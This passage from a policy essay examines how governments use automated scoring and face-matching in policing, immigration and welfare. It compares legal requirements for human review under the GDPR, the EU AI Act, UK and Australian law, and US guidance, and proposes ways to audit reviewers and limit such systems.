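Predictions are also leading to more roadside stops. 404 Media found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial records and other data and pass the results to local police, who then pull over people not suspected of any specific crime. Drivers may think they were stopped only for something like a broken tail light. Cushing (2026), in *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units*, suspects that one aim is to seize drivers' cash.

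Courts have so far dealt more with the stops and the data than with the software. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let immigration agents in Los Angeles resume stops that a lower court had restricted. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that ethnicity could be one relevant factor, and that citizens and legal residents would be free to go after a brief encounter. This assumes that agents can correctly establish who people are, which they now do partly with the app. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its enforcement tactics, including its use of the app, which they said agents had used more than 100,000 times.

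Tax records have had more protection because Congress restricted their use decades ago. In 2025 ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. A federal judge halted the sharing that November, finding that the agencies had probably broken the tax confidentiality law, although another judge had earlier declined to block the arrangement. That law gave people specific grounds to sue, but no comparable statute sets out what the government may do with a photograph that someone gave at an airport.

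### What kept tools within their limits

Who can change a tool's settings matters mainly because it affects how openly they have to do it. New Jersey's attorney general and legislature both made their state's system harsher, but they did so through published guidelines and laws, so researchers could look for the effect within a couple of years. ICE changed its detention tool on its own, and outsiders needed records requests and a lawsuit to find out exactly what it had done. Chicago's police also decided for themselves what their list was for.

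Writing a tool's purpose into law protects people against a different risk, that the tool will later be used for something else. That would have helped with Chicago's list and the border photographs, but not with ICE's detentions in New York, because the detention tool's purpose never changed. Officers used it to decide whom to detain both before and after it stopped recommending release.

None of these programmes had a cap on volume, and most of them grew where nothing else limited them. New Jersey made detention difficult and ended up with twice as many people on monitoring. Queensland's reviewers can reject a bad photograph, but the state can still install more cameras. For immigration enforcement, the government set a target instead of a limit, and in July 2025 Congress provided $45 billion for more detention space. A cap would be crude, and a state might need to exceed it in an unusually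 dangerous year. Legislators could then vote to raise it, which would at least require them to state how many people they want to detain or watch.

These are only a few cases, with very different politics behind them, and a government that wants mass detention can carry it out without software. But the contrast between New Jersey and ICE suggests that legal limits work best when the person affected can invoke them quickly. Someone jailed on a warrant in New Jersey sees a judge within 48 hours and gets a public defender before anyone checks their income. The people ICE detained in New York also had a legal right to an individual decision, but their lawyers, after winning an injunction in 2020 and a settlement in 2022, were back in court in 2025 asking for the same thing.

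## What the law asks of the human reviewer

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to look at the individual case, which is also what the detainees in New York won in court. The laws differ in how much that person must do, and hardly any require anyone to check whether the person does it well. People who value official discretion tend to think better rules could fix this. Green and critics who worry about the volume of enforcement would rather limit the systems themselves, because those limits still hold when a reviewer is tired, badly informed or afraid of a supervisor.

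### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, sets out three exceptions: the person agrees, a contract requires the decision, or a law authorises it.

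The last exception matters most here because governments write the laws. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention. When it relies on a law, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, which the article doesn't list. A non-binding introductory passage recommends human intervention and gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as examples of what a law may authorise. A welfare agency can therefore automate its fraud decisions if parliament allows it and adds some safeguards. Police come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

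*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It gave her a rough outline, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. According to the judgment, a bank employee had made the final decision on her loan. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have had to explain the score to her, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

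According to the law firm Michalsons, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The same reasoning could apply to a state. If a central office scores benefit claims and local caseworkers stop payments to nearly everyone with a high score, the central office is probably making automated decisions, even though a caseworker signs every letter.

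The ruling is hard to apply. A court needs to know how often officials follow the score, and few agencies publish that. Even when the figure is available, near-constant agreement may only mean the score is usually right. A score that only selects people for a check may also fall outside the rule, because a check might not affect them significantly enough. Many welfare scores in the Netherlands and Britain work this way.

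In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft by the member states dropped the proposal. The wider package was still under negotiation in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets conditions for reviewers who take part in a decision. Its main requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including many that states use in policing, migration and public benefits. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that reviewers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. *Article 26* requires the agency using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority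 and support.

An agency could meet these requirements with a well-trained official who has full authority to override the system but approves everything it produces. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum share of errors that reviewers may miss. One of the Act's recitals also excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging was basic arithmetic, so the Act probably wouldn't have covered it.

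Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly accept half of all false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept a quarter of them. But a lookalike who fools one person will often fool another, so the real share would be between a quarter and a half.

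A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and treats automatic log entries as a sufficient record of both checks. More importantly, the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are the areas where a false match is most likely to lead to arrest or deportation. An exception would be justified for urgent cases, since a patrol may have only one trained officer available when a wanted man walks past, but not for whole fields of government.

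For searches of recorded images, Article 26 requires police to get approval from a judge or an administrative authority no later than 48 hours after the search. They don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. American police were making a similar kind of identification when their software picked out Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio. However, the Act forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a match, which is close to what the judge in Osorio's case held.

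### Rules that start late

Most of these duties don't apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, including most live face recognition by police | February 2025 | In force |
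| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including policing, migration and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 | August 2030 |
| Older AI components of large EU databases, such as those on visas and asylum | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |

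A person whom an existing government system flags may therefore have to wait until 2030 for the Act's rules on oversight to apply.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Without the delay, agencies would have had to prove that their oversight was effective before anyone had agreed on how to measure it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. EDRi, by contrast, objects that the amendment weakened the Act before key safeguards had fully applied.

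### Britain redefines human involvement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions, though stricter conditions apply if they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, calls this a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

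A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count, with Parliament's approval. They could use this power to accept or rule out one-click approval.

The rules are weaker for police and weaker still for the intelligence services. Under the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, in force since February 2026, police can skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. That review comes after the decision has taken effect. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an analyst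 could have rejected the result, even if the analyst never opened the file.

The ICO has tried to be more demanding where it can. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, understand the system, and have the authority to alter the result. This applies to every case, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, and neither is having a person design the system. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did. The ICO's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply human involvement inconsistently.

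The ICO's guidance has a gap like the AI Act's. It doesn't treat a system as making a decision when the system only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. That makes sense for a shop that accepts certain payment cards. But a bad rule can do as much damage as a bad prediction, and an agency could describe an averaging formula as a simple rule.

### Australia after Robodebt

Australian social security law lets a computer program make decisions and treats them as the decisions of the department's head. Robodebt was unlawful because of how it calculated income, so having an official sign each debt would not have made it lawful.

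A legal requirement that an official consider a decision can also hurt the person it affects. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a computer-generated letter from the tax office appeared to let a taxpayer off the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He borrowed money and paid, but the office later asked for the interest. A Federal Court majority held that the letter wasn't a decision because no official had actually considered whether to waive the interest, so the taxpayer bore the cost of the office's mistake.

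The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. The government began consulting on a framework in late 2024. Separately, from 10 December 2026, agencies and companies must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or help to make. Few people who received a robodebt letter would have learned from such a policy that the figures in the letter were averages.

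Australia also replaced its Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal has a panel for cases that raise wider problems, and tribunal members must take the panel's guidance decisions into account. This deals more directly with the failure in Robodebt, where the department could lose the same argument hundreds of times without changing its practice. However, a department can still ignore a ruling until someone forces it to comply.

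### American guidance and state bills

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can count as high-impact whether or not a person reviews its output, which makes it harder for agencies to avoid the rules by having an employee sign off. Agencies had a year to test such systems, assess their impact, train staff, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements, for instance if they would seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum also doesn't cover national security systems, and a later administration can withdraw it.

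State laws vary more. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, Khan (2026) sorts them by how much they require of people. At the weakest end, a 2025 Virginia law requires a person to be involved in important criminal justice decisions but requires little of that person. A Kentucky law from the same year makes human review depend on the risk and the use. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become "an escape clause".

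Other bills would require reviewers to investigate for themselves. A 2026 bill in Washington State would stop schools from disciplining pupils based on a score unless someone independently investigates and considers the context. A California bill would require employers to gather their own evidence before acting on an algorithm's advice about a worker. Under a similar rule for face matches, police could not just look at the photograph again and would have to gather other evidence, for example by calling the suspect's bank.

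An early version of another California bill, on critical infrastructure, also addressed pressure from managers. It would have barred companies from using performance targets that push workers to accept a model's recommendations, but legislators later removed that provision.

### When disagreement takes longer

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next about particular migrants. The training materials refer to bail conditions and deportations, among other matters. Privacy International, a campaign group, spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

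The Home Office told the ICO that the programme saves staff from searching for the next suitable case, leaving more time for casework. Reasons for rejecting a recommendation could help the department find faulty rules, but it could learn as much from reasons for accepting one, which would also help a migrant's lawyer. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons.

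How much a reviewer can check depends on how much time they have. Suppose a system produces 2,000 flags a day, and five reviewers each have seven hours to check them. That leaves 63 seconds per flag, which may be enough to tell a wallet from a phone, but not to read a benefits file or check an alibi. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the five reviewers can do 210 a day, and the agency would need 48 reviewers to cover all 2,000.

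Suppose one minute is enough to judge a flag, writing reasons takes another five minutes, and 400 of the 2,000 flags are wrong. The table shows how many flags the five reviewers can clear in a day if they judge every one correctly.

| When reviewers must write reasons | Average time per flag | Flags cleared in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 minute | All 2,000 |
| Only when they reject a flag | 2 minutes | 1,050 |
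| Only when they accept a flag | 5 minutes | 420 |
| Always | 6 minutes | 350 |

Under a rule like IPIC's, reviewers can finish on time if they accept every flag, but they get through only about half if they reject every wrong one. To review all 2,000, they can reject at most 20 a day. A target of 2,000 a day would therefore have much the same effect as telling reviewers to accept wrong flags, even if their manager never did so.

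Requiring reasons only when reviewers accept a flag makes rejecting a flag easier than accepting it. This rule has some justification because the state should be able to explain why it is penalising someone, but it could also encourage a tired official to dismiss good cases. Requiring reasons for every decision is more neutral, but it needs nearly six times as many staff as requiring none.

### How an auditor could test the reviewers

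*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the reviewer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or the auditor can observe reviewers at work and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

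The checklist is cheap, but an office could tick every box and still miss most errors. Measuring performance costs more and needs people who can run such studies. The results may not apply to another office, and may go out of date when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, running a trial when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass.

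Planted errors, like the fake weapons in airport X-rays, are probably the best place to start. If reviewers reject 70 of 100 planted flags, their true rejection rate is likely to be between about 60% and 78%. If they reject 14 of 20, it could be between about 50% and 85%. An office that handles 2,000 flags a day could plant 100 in a week and add only about 1% to its work, so the objection about extra work is weak for large systems. It is stronger for a small office with unusual cases, where convincing fakes would take longer to make. The auditor must also remove the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

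The auditor can find out how often reviewers reject correct flags by giving a random sample of real cases, some accepted and some rejected, to experienced staff who have plenty of time and can't see the first decision. Successful appeals are a poor substitute because they leave out everyone who paid without appealing. Where the experienced staff disagree, the case probably had no single right answer.

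Computer logs can record how long each review took and whether the reviewer opened the underlying records. If most approvals take four seconds, reviewers are not reading the files in those cases. A long review is weaker evidence that the official read the file, since it can be left open unread. The auditor should also compare the time spent on accepted and rejected flags, to see whether rejecting a flag carries the sort of penalty that IPIC's design creates.

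It is harder to find out what happens to staff who disagree. An auditor could compare the appraisals, promotions and workloads of officials who override often with those of officials who rarely do. Someone who overrides constantly may just have poor judgement, so the useful comparison is between officials who did equally well on the planted errors. If there are only five reviewers, the sample will be too small to show much, and interviews would be better. The auditor could ask whether a supervisor has ever reversed an override that later proved correct, and what happened to staff who complained, as Colleen Taylor did.

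### Limits that do not depend on the reviewer

Even an office that passes every test may be reviewing something the state shouldn't do, or something the state does too much. A ban deals with the first problem most directly. EU police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a listed serious crime. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and, according to Mishcon de Reya, get permission from a judge or an independent authority. According to the text on Prighter, they can start without permission in urgent cases but must request it within 24 hours, and must stop and delete the data if it is refused.

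Bans prevent useful results as well as harmful ones. Rape is on the EU's list, so these rules might have allowed police to search for the man they found in Croydon, but probably not for many of the others they arrested there. Police can also continue a banned use in a slightly different form. FPF notes that adding a small artificial delay won't get a live system around the ban, but police could record a crowd and search the footage later under the weaker rules in Article 26. The AI Act also bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality, but allows tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts. A police force may therefore need a human reviewer to avoid the ban, which is close to what Green warned about.

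A warrant requires the police to commit to a reason for a search, and someone outside the agency to approve it, before anyone knows what it will find. But the judge depends on what the police choose to disclose and, like other human reviewers, may have little time. Agencies object that searches are often useful before they can show probable cause, as in the dispute over Section 702. A warrant probably works better for a search of one person's records than for a system that checks thousands of people an hour, unless the judge can also set limits on the system.

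A cap on volume could be less arbitrary if it were based on the time budget. If a proper review takes ten minutes, an agency with five reviewers could issue no more than 210 penalties a day. The agency might claim that three minutes is enough, so an outside auditor would have to set the review time. The agency could also hire more reviewers and penalise more people, but it would at least have to pay for them. The main objection is that a cap leaves some real offences unpunished, which is hard to defend to the victims.

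Limits on combining data prevent some flags from arising. Under the GDPR, an agency that collects data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one unless a law allows it. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies do with personal records. Since 1988, before agencies cut someone's federal benefits because of a computer match, the Act has also required them to verify the match independently and usually to give the person notice and time to respond. Robodebt would have had trouble meeting that rule. But the Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out many of the people ICE looks for, and it allows many exceptions. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the Act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

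More data can also protect people. Payroll records could have protected the families who lost child benefit in Britain, but a blanket limit on sharing could have kept even a conscientious caseworker from seeing them. A better rule might restrict the searches that produce flags but let officials look up extra records to clear someone already flagged. An official who looks up those records may still find a reason not to clear the person.

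Public registers help outsiders see which systems a government uses. The AI Act will bar public authorities from using a high-risk system they find is unregistered, but entries for policing and migration will go in a non-public section. De Troya and colleagues studied a Dutch city whose register lists 18 systems in use. They report that registers tend to reveal too little or be too technical for most residents, and suggest that ombudsmen and campaign groups may make better use of them. Writing the entries can also make an agency examine its own systems more carefully.

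Halting penalties during an appeal would have done the most for people in the welfare cases. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, because a person with no other income can't wait for a later one. Agencies object that people will appeal just to delay paying. Suppose an agency demands 4,000 from each of 1,000 people, a fifth of whom owe nothing, and all of them appeal. At 5% interest, waiting six months costs the agency 100,000. Collecting at once would take 800,000 from people who don't owe it. Some who do owe the money may spend it or leave the country before they pay, but the agency would have to lose more than 700,000 that way before the delay cost more than the wrongful demands.

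The halt doesn't help someone who never opens the letter or doesn't understand it, so the agency should also have to reach the person before it collects anything. A halt is also much harder to apply to detention, since a court can't release everyone who appeals. The nearest equivalent for detention is a quick hearing, such as the one New Jersey provides within 48 hours, and the state has to pay for enough judges and defence lawyers to make the hearing more than a formality.
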